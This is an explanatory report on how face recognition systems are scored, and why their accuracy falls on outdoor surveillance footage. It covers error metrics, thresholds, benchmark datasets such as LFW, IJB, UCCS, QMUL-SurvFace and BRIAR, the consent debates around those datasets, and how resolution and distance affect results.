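# Face recognition from outdoor surveillance cameras: how weather, blur and low resolution affect benchmark accuracy

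## How face recognition works and how it is scored

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of face images to determine whether they show the same person. Takeo Kanade built the first fully automated system in 1973 (Kim, Jain and Liu, *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition*, 2025). For decades afterwards, engineers chose what the computer should measure, such as the distances between points on the face or the texture of small patches. In the 2010s, deep neural networks replaced this approach. They learn the useful features from large collections of photographs, and the best now make very few errors on good portraits. Phones, airport gates and surveillance systems use the technology.

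Face recognition is especially hard with outdoor surveillance cameras because they film people who are far away, moving, badly lit and usually not looking at the lens. How much accuracy drops depends partly on what detail the image has lost and partly on how the test counts errors.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs independent tests of face recognition software. *Face Recognition* (Grother, 2026), by a NIST scientist, lists the conditions under which a search will succeed "100% of the time", with exceptions for cases such as twins. The algorithm must be a recent leading one, the database must contain a photograph of the person that is not too old, and the image must not have been manipulated. The image's defects must also stay within a "capture envelope" of limits on pose, lighting, blur, resolution, occlusion, compression and other factors. An image from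 an outdoor camera can easily exceed several of these limits at once.

### From camera image to decision

A face recognition system first needs a gallery, the set of enrolled people. Software converts one or more photographs of each person into a stored representation called a template. A probe is a new image of someone whose identity is in question. The software processes the probe in the same way, then compares the result with the stored templates.

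The first step is **detection**, in which a detector searches the frame for faces and draws a box around each one it finds. If it misses a small or dark face, the later steps cannot identify that face. In video, a later frame may make up for the miss. *NIST Face in Video Evaluation (FIVE)* (Hom, Grother and Ngan, 2025) counts someone as found if any part of the clip yields the right identity. Detectors can also mistake a piece of background for a face, which is called a misdetection.

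The next step is **alignment**, in which the software locates a few landmarks on the face, then shifts, turns and scales the image so that they land in standard positions. *ArcFace* (Deng, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses five landmarks and produces a crop of 112 × 112 pixels. A face 20 pixels wide in the frame is enlarged to fit this crop but gains no detail. Landmarks are harder to find in surveillance images, as *KeyPoint Relative Position Encoding for Face Recognition* (2024) points out, and conventional networks depend on a properly aligned face, according to *Person Recognition at Altitude and Range* (2025). A poor image can therefore disrupt alignment as well as the later extraction of features. *Predicting Performance of a Face Recognition System Based on Image Quality* (2015) describes earlier experiments, on pre-deep-learning systems, in which bad lighting caused the software to misplace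 the eyes and also made the features harder to extract.

**Embedding** is the step where the network turns the crop into a list of numbers, often 512 of them. Missing detail affects this step most directly. Kim and colleagues observe that low-quality surveillance images often lack facial details, so networks must rely on cues such as beards and hair colour, which many people share. When there are several images of a person, the simplest template is the average of their embeddings, which gives a blurred frame the same weight as a sharp one.

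**Comparison** reduces two embeddings, a and b, to one similarity score. The usual choice is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos θ = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The score is 1 when the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and about 0 when they have nothing in common. A poor probe usually lowers the right person's score. But the network produces an embedding for any image it receives, and that embedding can be close to a stranger's. Grother gives an example of a 32 × 24 pixel face that scored high against a 142 × 142 image of somebody else. This is only one pair, but it shows that bad images can cause false matches as well as misses.

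The last step is to compare the score with a **threshold**, T, which the system's owner chooses. A score at or above T counts as a match. Most of what follows depends on the choice of T.

### What the network learns from

How well the embedding works depends on its training, and the training images are mostly photographs from the web. ArcFace, a method by Deng and colleagues, shows why this matters.

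During training, the network classifies each photograph as one of the people in the training set. Each person has a "centre", a direction in the 512-dimensional space, and the network has to place the photograph at a smaller angle to the right centre than to any other. This alone leaves neighbouring identities almost touching, which is not enough separation for recognising people who were never in the training set. ArcFace therefore adds a fixed margin of 0.5 radians, about 29 degrees, to the angle between a photograph and its own centre before calculating the error. A photograph 30 degrees from its centre is treated as if it were 59 degrees away, so the network has to move it closer. This produces tight clusters with gaps between them. On Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a test set of web photographs, one ArcFace network placed images on average 28 degrees from their own person's centre,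 while the nearest other person's centre was on average 67 degrees away.

Nothing in this recipe refers to image quality. The main training set in the ArcFace experiments held 5.8 million images of 85,000 people, and the largest that Kim and colleagues list has 42 million images of 2 million people. Developers typically assemble such sets through search engines and social media, often by looking for celebrities. Published pictures of celebrities are mostly close, well lit and in focus, so the features that the network learns are the ones that separate people in pictures of that kind. The few bad images in the set face the same fixed margin as the good ones, even where no identity is left to recover, and the survey notes that this "may hurt low-quality samples". (Quality-adaptive training, a later remedy, varies the margin with the image.)

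ArcFace reached 99.83% on LFW. On IJB-S, a set of surveillance videos of 202 people, the best method in the survey's tables gets about 73%. Bad images probably account for much of the difference, but the tasks also differ, since the LFW score is for verification and the IJB-S score is for identification.

### Three tasks, one set of scores

Verification means deciding whether two images or templates show the same person, as in a passport check. Closed-set identification means finding out who a probe is when the person is known to be in the gallery. In open-set identification, the person may not be in the gallery, so the system must either name the probe or reject it. A watchlist search on a street is open-set because almost no one who walks past is on the list.

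The same scores can look excellent or poor depending on the task. In an example with invented scores, the gallery contains five people and there are three probes: a sharp image of Anna, a blurred image of Ben, and an image of a stranger.

| Probe | Anna | Ben | Chloe | David | Ewa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna, sharp | **0.71** | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Ben, blurred | 0.14 | **0.34** | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.11 |
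| Stranger | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.08 | **0.41** | 0.22 |

In verification, each probe comes with a claimed identity, and the system accepts or rejects the claim by comparing its score with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.40, it correctly accepts Anna's claim to be Anna (0.71), wrongly rejects Ben's claim to be Ben (0.34), and wrongly accepts the stranger's claim to be David (0.41).

A closed-set test includes only enrolled people, so it leaves out the stranger. It also doesn't use the threshold. Anna and Ben each score highest against their own gallery entry, at 0.71 and 0.34, so both count equally as correct and the accuracy is 100%.

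Under open-set rules, the system finds Anna. It misses Ben because his score is too low, even though his name is at the top of the list. It returns David for the stranger, an error that on a real watchlist could lead the police to stop the wrong man.

### The error rates

Verification has two error rates, both of which count comparisons:

- False match rate, FMR(T) = different-person comparisons scoring at or above T ÷ all different-person comparisons
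- False non-match rate, FNMR(T) = same-person comparisons scoring below T ÷ all same-person comparisons

Identification rates count searches. Here N is the number of people in the gallery:

- Rank-1 accuracy = searches for enrolled people in which the right identity gets the highest score ÷ all searches for enrolled people
- False negative identification rate (the miss rate), FNIR(N, T) = searches for enrolled people that do not return the right identity at or above T ÷ all searches for enrolled people
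- True positive identification rate, TPIR = 1 − FNIR
- False positive identification rate, FPIR(N, T) = searches for strangers that return anyone at or above T ÷ all searches for strangers

Some tests also demand that the right identity appear among the top R candidates; in the example R is 1. The table of scores holds two same-person comparisons and thirteen different-person ones, which gives the following results at three thresholds:

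| Threshold | FMR | FNMR | Rank-1 | TPIR | FNIR | FPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2/13 | 0/2 | 2/2 | 2/2 | 0/2 | 1/1 |
| 0.40 | 1/13 | 1/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/1 |
| 0.45 | 0/13 | 1/2 | 2/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0/1 |

Rank-1 accuracy stays the same. Any threshold low enough to find Ben also raises an alarm for the stranger, because the stranger's best score is higher than Ben's.

False matches pile up as the gallery grows, since every extra entry is another chance for a stranger to resemble someone. If a search amounts to N independent comparisons, then, as Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2021) set out in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2*,

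FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N

which is roughly N × FMR while the result is small. An FMR of one in a million sounds negligible. Against a watchlist of 10,000 it produces a false alarm for about 1% of strangers, and against 12 million people it would produce one for practically everybody. (Some algorithms adjust their scores for gallery size, and for them the formula doesn't hold.)

Error rates also depend on how a test counts images the software cannot process. Grother and colleagues count a failure to find a face or make a template as a miss. Suppose the software fails on 10% of the probes and misses 5% of the rest. The FNIR is then 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%, but excluding the failures would give 5%. With outdoor footage, this choice can easily change the FNIR by more than the difference between two algorithms. Failed images also lower the FPIR, because a stranger whose face the software cannot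 process will never trigger a false alarm.

For video, Hom and colleagues calculate the false positive identification rate (FPIR) per person, so a stranger who triggers several alarms in one clip counts as one false positive. This requires knowing how many people appear in the footage. That number was unknown in NIST's 2015 video test, so NIST could report only the number of false positives. False positive identifications per image (FPIPI) divides false matches by the number of camera images, so it is not interchangeable with FPIR.

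### Moving the threshold

Raising T removes false matches but adds misses, and lowering it does the reverse. The right setting depends on policy, and usually on how many staff can review the results. Grother and colleagues describe a passport office that handles 10,000 applications a day and can review ten cases an hour. It might aim for an FPIR of 0.024, or at most 240 false alarms a day. A detective with one photograph from a bank robbery can do without a threshold and look through the whole candidate list. A watchlist camera is at the other extreme, with a huge number of searches, few people to check the results, and a low chance that any given passer-by is on the list. It needs a high threshold, which the match score for a blurred face is less likely to reach.

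The choice of measure can greatly change the reported accuracy, even with good photographs. In NIST's 2021 tests on police mugshots, with 12 million people enrolled, the best algorithms failed to rank the right person first in roughly 0.1% of searches. When NIST allowed only one stranger in a thousand to trigger a false alarm, the two best algorithms missed between 3% and 5%, and all the others that NIST plotted missed more than 8%. Those algorithms are old now, but the choice of measure still matters for the same reason. On the surveillance videos of IJB-S, Kim and colleagues measured a rank-1 accuracy of 62.0%, but a TPIR of 46.1% at an FPIR of 1%. After they added 10,000 other people to the gallery, the figures fell to 48.4% and 38.0%.

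A hit rate is therefore of little use on its own. Any system can reach a TPIR close to 100% if its owner accepts enough false alarms, or avoid false alarms entirely by never reporting a match. Even specialists report one rate without the other, as in the abstract of the same survey, which cites a miss rate of 0.13% in a gallery of 12.4 million without giving the threshold or FPIR. Grother and colleagues call it "bad practice" to run a test without any strangers. Developers who know that every probe has a match can exploit that fact, and the test doesn't measure how well the system rejects strangers.

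Quoting the threshold instead of the FPIR doesn't help much when comparing products. Some developers score from 0 to 1 and others from 300 to 10,000, and NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) warns that a score is not a probability that two faces match. The effect of a threshold also depends on the images. Deng and colleagues found that differences in pose and age widened the angles between photographs of the same person, so the best threshold changed from one test set to the next. At a fixed threshold, both error rates generally shift between cameras, or between indoors and outdoors. An operator who has tuned a system to a 1% FPIR on passport photographs therefore doesn't know what its FPIR will be on a camera above a street until someone measures it there.

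## From web photographs to outdoor cameras: how the test images are collected

A face recognition benchmark is a fixed set of images with known identities, plus scoring rules, that researchers use to compare systems. It can only measure accuracy on faces that its makers could obtain, find in the picture and name. Difficult faces tend to drop out at each step, so the collection method partly determines how high the scores can go.

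### Labeled Faces in the Wild

Most early face datasets came from laboratories, where researchers photographed volunteers under varied lighting or in different poses. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues (2007), in *Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW), argued that a realistic mixture of faces was hard to stage because nobody knew what share of the people should be smiling or wearing sunglasses. They instead took news photographs that Tamara Berg at Berkeley had collected from the web and ran the open-source Viola-Jones face detector on them. Then they removed detections that weren't faces, people they couldn't name from the caption or from general knowledge, and duplicates. This left 13,233 images of 5,749 people, of whom 4,069 appear only once.

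News editors and the Viola-Jones face detector had both filtered this collection. Editors seldom publish blurred or badly lit portraits, and the detector mainly finds faces that look roughly towards the camera. Huang and colleagues used Viola-Jones because they wanted images like those that the first stage of a real system would produce, so that others could work on alignment and recognition without also building a detector. But they acknowledged that LFW contains few pictures in very poor light, few side views, and few faces seen from below or from above, which is the angle at which a surveillance camera on a pole records most faces.

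The test is also fairly easy. A system must decide whether two photographs show the same person, and the different-person pairs are drawn at random, so the two people often look nothing alike. Labeled Faces in the Wild now warns on its home page against reading too much into the results. It says that low resolution, poor lighting, extreme pose and strong occlusion are not a major part of the set, that the set contains no babies and very few children or people over 80, and that it was not published to vet commercial products.

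### How the web benchmarks filled up

Systems improved quickly on photographs of this kind. The table gives some of the scores researchers have reported. FMR stands for false match rate.

| Benchmark | Measure | Score (year) |
|---|---|---|
| LFW | Verification accuracy | 92.42% (2012), 99.15% (2014), 99.63% (2015), 99.83% (2017) |
| MegaFace | Identification in a gallery with a million distractors | 99.801% (2018) |
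| CFP-FP | Verification of frontal against profile photographs | 99.32% (2025) |
| IJB-A | Same-person comparisons accepted at an FMR of 1% | 82.2% (2017) |
| IJB-C | Same-person comparisons accepted at an FMR of 0.01% | 97.99% (2025) |

The LFW and MegaFace scores come from *Surveillance Face Recognition Challenge* (Cheng, Zhu and Gong, 2018), and the two 2025 scores come from the survey by Kim and colleagues. The LFW test has 3,000 same-person and 3,000 different-person pairs, so an accuracy of 99.83% means about ten wrong answers. The LFW home page lists seven pairs in this test that are wrongly labelled as the same person, two of which involve photographs of different men called Jim O'Brien. A system that correctly tells the people in these pairs apart is marked wrong, so up to seven of the ten errors may be correct answers. Researchers call a benchmark saturated when, as here, it can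 no longer separate the leading systems.

MegaFace also uses web photographs but makes the search larger. It adds a million photographs of 690,000 people to the gallery as distractors, and the system has to find the right person among them. MegaFace also used an automatic detector to find the faces. The score of 99.801% suggests that a large gallery is not much of an obstacle when the photographs are good.

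Klare, Klein and colleagues (2015), in *Pushing the Frontiers of Unconstrained Face Detection and Recognition*, blamed the face detector for limiting which faces were tested. Systems at the time accepted about 99% of same-person pairs at an FMR of 1%, but only on faces that a standard detector could find, and nobody knew their accuracy on the rest. NIST counts a face that the software can't process as a miss, but this rule doesn't account for faces that were never included in the test.

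Klare and colleagues therefore built IARPA Janus Benchmark A (IJB-A) with money from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. They chose 500 public figures from around the world, searched the web for freely licensed pictures and videos of them, and paid crowd workers to draw a box around every head, with at least five workers per image. Other workers compared each image with a good reference photograph to find the right person, then marked the eyes and the base of the nose. The benchmark includes full profiles and faces that Viola-Jones would have missed.

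*IARPA Janus Benchmark-B Face Dataset*, by Whitelam, Taborsky and colleagues, reports that the best entry in an early challenge on IJB-A accepted only 82.2% of same-person comparisons at an FMR of 1%, compared with more than 99% on LFW. IJB-A still used pictures of celebrities from the web. The newly admitted faces probably caused much of the drop, although IJB-A also mixes in video frames and compares templates made from several images.

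IJB-A has so few people that it is hard to measure a false match rate (FMR) of one in 100,000 reliably. Each test round used 167 people, which gives 167 × 166 ÷ 2 = 13,861 different pairs. Extra images of the same people add comparisons but no new faces. IJB-B (2017) has 1,845 people and 8 million different-person comparisons. To choose the people, Whitelam and colleagues took 10,000 names from an online database, half men and half women from ten regions of the world, and ranked them by the number of freely licensed YouTube videos. This favours people who appear on camera a lot. IJB-C followed in December 2017 with 3,531 people, whom NIST's *IARPA Janus Benchmark C* (2017) describes as "celebrities and Internet personalities".

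IJB-C is now close to saturation as well. One version of ArcFace, a system from 2018, scores 96.03% in the survey by Kim and colleagues, and the best system they list scores only two percentage points higher. Profile views and odd angles, which once set the Janus benchmarks apart, now reduce the best systems' accuracy only slightly if the photograph is reasonably good.

### The move outdoors

Long-range face datasets are as old as LFW. *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* (2025) lists eight from 2007 to 2014, with cameras 50 to 400 metres away. The largest had 308 people and the smallest 16. They probably stayed small because it is much harder to label faces with names outdoors. Outdoor footage lacks the captions that identify people in news photographs, so the makers of outdoor datasets have had to recruit volunteers, match faces by eye, or reuse someone else's labels.

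For IIT Madras' *FR_SURV Surveillance Face Database*, researchers asked 51 people to walk along a lane while a camera filmed them from 50 to 100 metres away and 20 to 25 metres up. They photographed the same people indoors for the gallery. Then they ran the Viola-Jones face detector on the footage and picked out 20 nearly frontal faces per person by hand, which left out the steep and sideways views that such a high camera also produces. The probes are about 33 × 33 pixels when tightly cropped, compared with 150 × 150 in the gallery. Because the poses vary so little, a low score on FR_SURV is easier to attribute to image quality, including the difference between indoor and outdoor light, than a low score on most later sets. SCface (2011), with 130 people, also used cooperative participants.

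The University of Colorado Colorado Springs (UCCS) photographed people who didn't know about the camera. *Unconstrained Face Detection and Open-Set Face Recognition Challenge* (Günther, Hu and colleagues, 2017) describes a camera that took one picture per second of a campus pavement from 100 to 150 metres away, on 20 days between February 2012 and September 2013. The students were walking, talking and looking at their phones, in sun and in snow. The researchers drew more than 70,000 boxes around faces by hand because, as they explain in UCCS's *Addressing concerns from the non research community*, an automatic detector "selects only easy faces".

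Hand labelling has its own limits, because the annotators had no names and had to judge by eye which faces belonged to the same person. They couldn't assign an identity to about half of the faces. These faces can serve as strangers in the test, so they can be used to measure false alarms but not missed matches. Some may belong to enrolled people whom the annotators failed to recognise, in which case a correct match counts as a false alarm. Kasım, Boult and colleagues (2024), in *Watchlist Challenge*, cleaned up the labels for a new release but still suspected problems among the unknown faces.

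Cheng and colleagues got around this for QMUL-SurvFace by combining 17 datasets from research on re-identification, the task of following a person from one camera to another by the whole body. Because the identity label belongs to the whole body, a face can have one even if nobody could recognise it. The faces measure 24 × 20 pixels on average. But the dataset still relied on an automatic detector, which found a face in only 52.6% of 881,065 images, and 23% of the people dropped out entirely. Some of the lost images presumably show people from behind, and others show faces too dark, blurred or small for the detector. The losses also varied by source. The detector found 34 faces in the 900 images of one source and nearly 68,000 in the 79,000 images of another. A single source supplies 69% of all the faces, so its cameras strongly affect any score on the benchmark.

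The table sets these collections beside two later ones for which researchers recorded their own outdoor video.

| Set | Camera and distance | People | Faces and labels | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR_SURV | Surveillance camera 20–25 m up, 50–100 m away | 51 | Viola-Jones, then near-frontal faces picked by hand | IIT Madras |
| Colorado (2013, enlarged by 2017) | Telephoto camera, 100–150 m | 1,732 | Boxes drawn by hand, identities matched by eye | UCCS |
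| QMUL-SurvFace (2018) | Cameras of 17 older datasets, distances vary | 15,573 | Automatic detector, identities from the older datasets | Cheng and colleagues |
| IJB-S (2018) | Cameras at different heights on a US defence site, up to 150 m | 202 | Good upper-body pictures as gallery, video as probes | Kim and colleagues |
| BRIAR, collections 1–4 (2025) | Ground, rooftop and drone cameras, up to 1,000 m | 1,760, of whom 587 only indoors | Volunteers with numbers in place of names | *Expanding on the BRIAR Dataset* |

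DroneSURF (2019) used a camera on a drone. Two other recent sets, HBRC-500 (2023) and Accenture-MM1 (2024), contain footage of 250 and 227 people, filmed from up to 500 metres away. Distances have therefore grown much faster than the number of people, excluding QMUL-SurvFace, which involved no new filming. Because 227 people form only about 25,700 different pairs, very low false match rates are hard to measure on the newest long-range sets, as they are on IJB-A.

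### Three changes at once

The Colorado set differs from LFW in three ways: its images are worse, its subjects aren't posing, and many of its probes show people who aren't in the gallery. If a system scores 99% on LFW and far less on the Colorado set, it isn't obvious which difference is responsible.

The first two changes are hard to separate because one often causes the other. Someone who reads a phone while walking past tilts their face down, and their movement can blur it. Raising the camera makes the angle steeper and, at a given horizontal distance, puts the camera further from the face. Sorting images into "blurred" and "sharp" therefore partly sorts them by whether the person was moving.

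Strangers make the problem worse because their effect depends on image quality. In the invented example of Anna and Ben, blur did not reduce accuracy in the closed-set test, and the stranger would have caused no error if Ben's image had been sharp. Only with both blur and a stranger did the system have to either miss Ben or raise a false alarm. The fall in accuracy in such cases cannot be correctly divided between blur and strangers, and the IJB-S and Colorado results probably include many of these cases.

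Some comparisons hold some conditions fixed. Kim and colleagues measured both IJB-S scores on the same videos and people, so the 16-point gap between rank-1 accuracy and TPIR comes from the stricter task, given images of that quality. The 99.32% accuracy on CFP-FP's profile photographs suggests that turning the head reduces accuracy only slightly in a sharp picture, though it may reduce it more in a small one.

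Researchers can isolate the effect of image quality by degrading good photographs with software, which keeps the person, pose and task the same. NIST's package for IJB-C includes a program for this. The resulting images are less realistic, however, and Cheng and colleagues argue that shrinking sharp photographs does not reproduce the difficulty of recognizing faces that were small when filmed. Filming the same person under many conditions avoids this problem. The BRIAR team does so indoors and at several distances outdoors, and records the weather for each clip. This requires volunteers for up to four hours each, and they know they are being filmed.

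### Consent

Most of the people in the web benchmarks had no say in being included. The Janus sets use pictures with Creative Commons licences, which cover the copyright in a photograph but do not show that the person in it agreed to take part in face recognition research. According to Kim and colleagues, the makers of MS-Celeb-1M and VGGFace2, two large training sets from the web, withdrew them because the people shown had not consented. Two of the systems in the 2024 challenge by Kasım and colleagues were still trained on MS1MV2 and MS1MV3, refined versions of MS-Celeb-1M.

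The Colorado set drew criticism in the press because the university had photographed students without their knowledge. UCCS replied that the articles contained factual errors. Researchers could obtain the images only under a licence, so they were never in the public domain. Government agencies had funded the research, but according to the university's records no US agency had ever downloaded the data. UCCS also disputed that this was the "largest surveillance" benchmark because many face datasets were larger, but that comparison includes sets of web photographs. Cheng and colleagues, counting only surveillance sets, had called the Colorado set the largest in the public domain.

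UCCS says that the campus review board classified the collection as "exempt" because the researchers observed people in a public space, where there is no expectation of privacy, and did not interact with them. Kasım and colleagues later wrote that the board's approval covered the collection, which they said took place on the university's "private premises". That description fits poorly with the argument about public space, although a campus can be private property and still be open to everyone. The board made its decision without asking the students.

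UCCS offers to delete the images of anyone who asks, and to tell researchers who already have the data to do the same. But a student has to know that the set exists and, because it contains no names, send in a photograph for comparison. UCCS admits that face recognition software would not find all the matches and that someone would have to go through many blurry images by hand.

The university did take the set down for a time, but it gives a technical reason. After a publication analysed the metadata in the image files, the makers realised that competitors could use it to narrow down the likely matches, which made the set unsuitable for competitions. Kasım and colleagues removed the metadata before the 2024 release and describe this as a response to earlier criticism. The removal prevents competitors from using the metadata and reveals less about when and how the images were collected. The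 release still contains the faces of people who haven't agreed to be included.

BRIAR, a US government programme, recruits volunteers. A review board approved the recruitment, the informed consent and the handling of the data. Each participant gets a number that the dataset does not link to a name. Participants may withdraw at any time, and their pictures can appear in publications only with separate consent. Anyone who wants the data needs approval from the government sponsor, a data use agreement and a review by the board responsible for the dataset.

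The drawback of using volunteers is that they act on instructions. Most of the outdoor filming takes place in a 10 × 10 metre square, where a supervisor asks people to stand facing along coloured lines, walk about at random, stack boxes or pretend to take a phone call. In one exercise they look for the cameras and point at them, unlike the people filmed on the Colorado pavement. This probably produces more usable views of the face than a real street would, but measuring the difference would require also filming people who are unaware of the cameras.

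The BRIAR team tried to reduce this problem in its fourth collection by building a mock street with shopfronts, a parked car and a small market. Participants received toy money and a list of optional activities, and several people wandered around at once. They presumably behaved more naturally there than in the square. But the mock street is indoors, so this footage lacks the weather and long distances that BRIAR was set up to study.

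## Low resolution: how many pixels reach the face

The resolution of a face is the number of pixels that cover it in the camera's image. A common measure is the interocular distance, the number of pixels between the centres of the eyes. This number depends on the physical gap between the eyes, the distance to the person, the focal length of the lens and the width of one pixel on the sensor.

### From the lens to the face

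Light from each eye passes through the centre of the lens in a straight line and lands on the sensor behind it. The two lines form a large triangle in front of the lens and a small one of the same shape behind it. If the eyes are E apart and the person is at distance D, a lens of focal length f produces images of the eyes that lie f × E ÷ D apart. Dividing by the pixel width p gives the result in pixels:

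interocular distance = (f × E) ÷ (D × p)

All the lengths must be in the same unit. An adult's eyes are about 63 mm apart.

The camera that photographed students in Colorado was a Canon 7D with an 800 mm telephoto lens, according to Cheng and colleagues. The 7D's sensor is 22.3 mm wide and has 5,184 pixels across, so each pixel is about 0.0043 mm (4.3 micrometres) wide. For a student 100 m away, this gives

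(800 × 63) ÷ (100,000 × 0.0043) ≈ 117 pixels

Security cameras usually have much shorter lenses. With a 4 mm lens, pixels 0.003 mm wide and a person only 10 m away, the result is

(4 × 63) ÷ (10,000 × 0.003) ≈ 8 pixels

The student's face is 14 times as large in the image even though the student is ten times further away, so the size of a face in an image depends on more than distance.

A long lens has a narrow view. At 100 m, the Colorado camera covers a strip less than 3 m wide. The security camera, if its sensor is 1,920 pixels wide, covers about 14 m at 10 m. Someone who wants to watch a whole entrance with one camera will normally choose the short lens and get small faces. Smaller pixels would put more pixels on each face without narrowing the view, but each pixel would collect less light.

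The formula assumes the person faces the camera. Turning the head by 60 degrees halves the interocular distance in the image. The formula also measures pixels rather than detail, so an out-of-focus face can have plenty of pixels and still be useless for recognition.

### A test at 100 metres

Komaty, Luevano and colleagues (2026), in *GaitFace*, filmed 70 volunteers outdoors with and without optical zoom, and measured the faces:

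| Camera | Distance | Pixels between the eyes | Face crop in pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| With optical zoom | 100 m | 55 | 210 × 250 |
| Without zoom | 100 m | 4 | 18 × 22 |
| Without zoom | 3 m | 115 | 450 × 520 |

According to the formula, someone who walks from 100 m to 3 m from the camera should appear 33 times as large if the lens stays the same. Dividing the 115 pixels at 3 m by 33 gives 3.5 pixels at 100 m, where the team measured 4 ± 1.2.

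The volunteers had enrolled indoors with the front camera of a phone, and four recognition networks compared these images with the outdoor ones. With zoom and a single enrolment image, the networks wrongly rejected between 0.9% and 1.8% of same-person comparisons, at a threshold that gives a false match rate (FMR) of 1% on the web photographs of IJB-C. Without zoom, the networks did little better than guessing on images from a third-floor camera. Their equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where false matches and false non-matches are equally common, was between 37% and 44%, compared with 50% for guessing.

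The zoom camera also stood on the third floor and captured the same people from the same distance and height. This is good evidence that the lens made most of the difference. However, the zoomed faces were uncompressed stills and the others came from video, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pixel count.

A ground-floor camera, also without zoom, scored much higher. After combining 40 frames per probe and ten enrolment images, the best networks accepted about 80% of same-person comparisons. The scoring might explain the gap, because the 80% is a hit rate at the IJB-C threshold, and on faces this small that threshold may accept far more than 1% of strangers. The camera's height can hardly explain it. Komaty and colleagues list elevated viewpoints among the causes of failure, but a camera 10 m up looks down at a person 100 m away by only about 6 degrees.

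The ranking of the networks also changed. With zoom, LVFace, the largest of the four, made the fewest errors and EdgeFace, about an eighth of its size, made the most. On the tiny ground-floor faces, EdgeFace did better than LVFace. The team suspects that large networks depend more on fine detail. If so, a buyer who chooses the network that does best on sharp photographs could end up with the wrong one for a wide-angle camera.

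### What disappears as a face shrinks

Fine texture is the first detail lost as resolution falls. A mole 3 mm across covers between five and six pixels in the Colorado example and less than half a pixel in the security camera's image. In *FaceMoE*, Narayan and Patel (2026) mapped the parts of the face to which a network responded most strongly. It responded most to skin texture and the areas around landmarks such as the eyes in sharp images, and to broad shapes in small ones. A network comparing a sharp gallery photograph with a small probe may therefore rely on different features in each image.

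Low resolution also makes faces harder to align accurately. A one-pixel error in locating an eye is less than 2% of the distance between the eyes when that distance is 55 pixels, but 25% when it is 4 pixels. In *Improving Low-Resolution Face Recognition under Limited Data*, Luevano, Öztürk and colleagues (2026) ran the same network on the same small faces with two alignment programs. Rank-1 accuracy was 54.5% with one and 59.7% with the other.

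As faces get smaller, recognition can become unreliable well before the detector stops finding them. TinyFace, a benchmark of small faces, includes detected faces only 6 pixels tall. In another test, Luevano and colleagues shrank the probe photographs and kept the threshold fixed. At 14 pixels, all their networks rejected more than 90% of same-person pairs. False matches had already become rarer at 28 pixels, presumably because the scores of all pairs were falling. With a sharp gallery and a fixed threshold, small faces may therefore mostly cause missed matches.

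SCface, a set of images from indoor surveillance cameras, shows the effect of size with the fewest other factors involved. According to *Exploring Factors for Improving Low Resolution Face Recognition* (2019), five cameras photographed 130 people at distances of 1.0, 2.6 and 4.2 m, and the gallery contains a good frontal photograph of each person. The cameras were slightly above head height. By the formula, a face at 4.2 m has less than a quarter of its width at 1 m and about an eighteenth of its area. Faces at 4.2 m are only about 20 pixels high.

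In *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022), an ArcFace network missed none of the same-person comparisons at the shortest distance and about 65% at the longest. In *Meet-in-the-middle* (2022), the deeper of two networks reached a rank-1 accuracy at 4.2 m of 50.6% after training on one set of web photographs and 74.6% after training on another. With the same training set, it scored only about 11 points higher than the shallower network.

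Two years later, the problem had largely disappeared. In *Quo Vadis RankList-based System in Face Recognition?*, Zhang and Günther (2024) tested a network whose training included simulated air turbulence. At a false match rate of one in a thousand, it accepted 100% of same-person comparisons at the shortest distance, 99.5% at the middle distance and 95.3% at the longest. So 20 pixels can be enough to confirm someone's identity, at least when the person has cooperated, the camera is indoors and the gallery photograph is good.

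### Small faces without cooperation

TinyFace and QMUL-SurvFace, both from 2018, have faces of about this size but no cooperative subjects. Cheng, Zhu and Gong (2018), in *Low-Resolution Face Recognition*, took the TinyFace images from two collections of social-media photographs. The benchmark therefore contains no surveillance footage, though later papers often use it as a stand-in for it. The researchers ran a face detector, threw out every face larger than 32 × 32 pixels and spent about 280 working hours removing false detections. The remaining 169,403 faces average 20 pixels high and 16 wide. Only 15,975 of them, from 5,139 people, have identity labels.

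The closed-set identification test compares 3,728 probes with a gallery of 4,443 images of the same people, plus 153,428 unlabelled faces. The gallery faces are as small as the probes, whereas a police watchlist would normally contain decent portraits.

Narayan and Patel list a rank-1 accuracy of 63.7% for CurricularFace, a network from 2020, and 75.8% for KP-RPE, from 2024. Their own system, FaceMoE, reached 76.2% in June 2026. Dilaver and Riggan reported about the same accuracy in September 2026 in *Low-Quality Face Recognition using Center Aligned Representations and Local Margin Constraints*. FaceMoE correctly identified about 14 more probes than KP-RPE, out of 3,728. Some of the remaining face images may not contain enough information to identify anyone, and better training would not help with those.

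Networks small enough to run on a phone do worse. *FaceLiVTv2* (2026) reports between 46% and 50% for its four versions. Luevano and colleagues got 61.4% from another compact network, but they warn that differences in alignment can shift scores by tens of points between papers.

QMUL-SurvFace contains 463,507 images from surveillance cameras. Cheng and colleagues tested five networks on it in 2018, and CentreFace usually performed best. Its verification accuracy was 88.0%, while the best systems had already passed 99.8% on Labeled Faces in the Wild. In closed-set identification, its rank-1 accuracy was 29.9%, compared with 65.2% on MegaFace, even though MegaFace includes a million distractors. The correct person was in the top 20 for 61.1% of the SurvFace probes.

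For the open-set test, the researchers put 3,000 people on a watchlist and searched it with 182,323 images. They used a lenient rule, counting a hit if the right person scored above the threshold and was among the top 20 candidates. The table gives CentreFace's true positive identification rate (TPIR) at three false positive identification rates (FPIR), and results from three related tests in the same paper.

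| Probe images | People on the watchlist | TPIR at FPIR 30% | at FPIR 10% | at FPIR 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QMUL-SurvFace | 3,000 | 27.3% | 13.8% | 3.1% |
| Web photographs shrunk to 24 × 20 | 3,000 | 39.9% | 14.0% | 5.8% |
| QMUL-SurvFace, smaller test | 100 | 52.0% | 35.0% | 13.0% |
| Colorado telephoto images | 100 | 96.1% | 90.4% | 80.7% |

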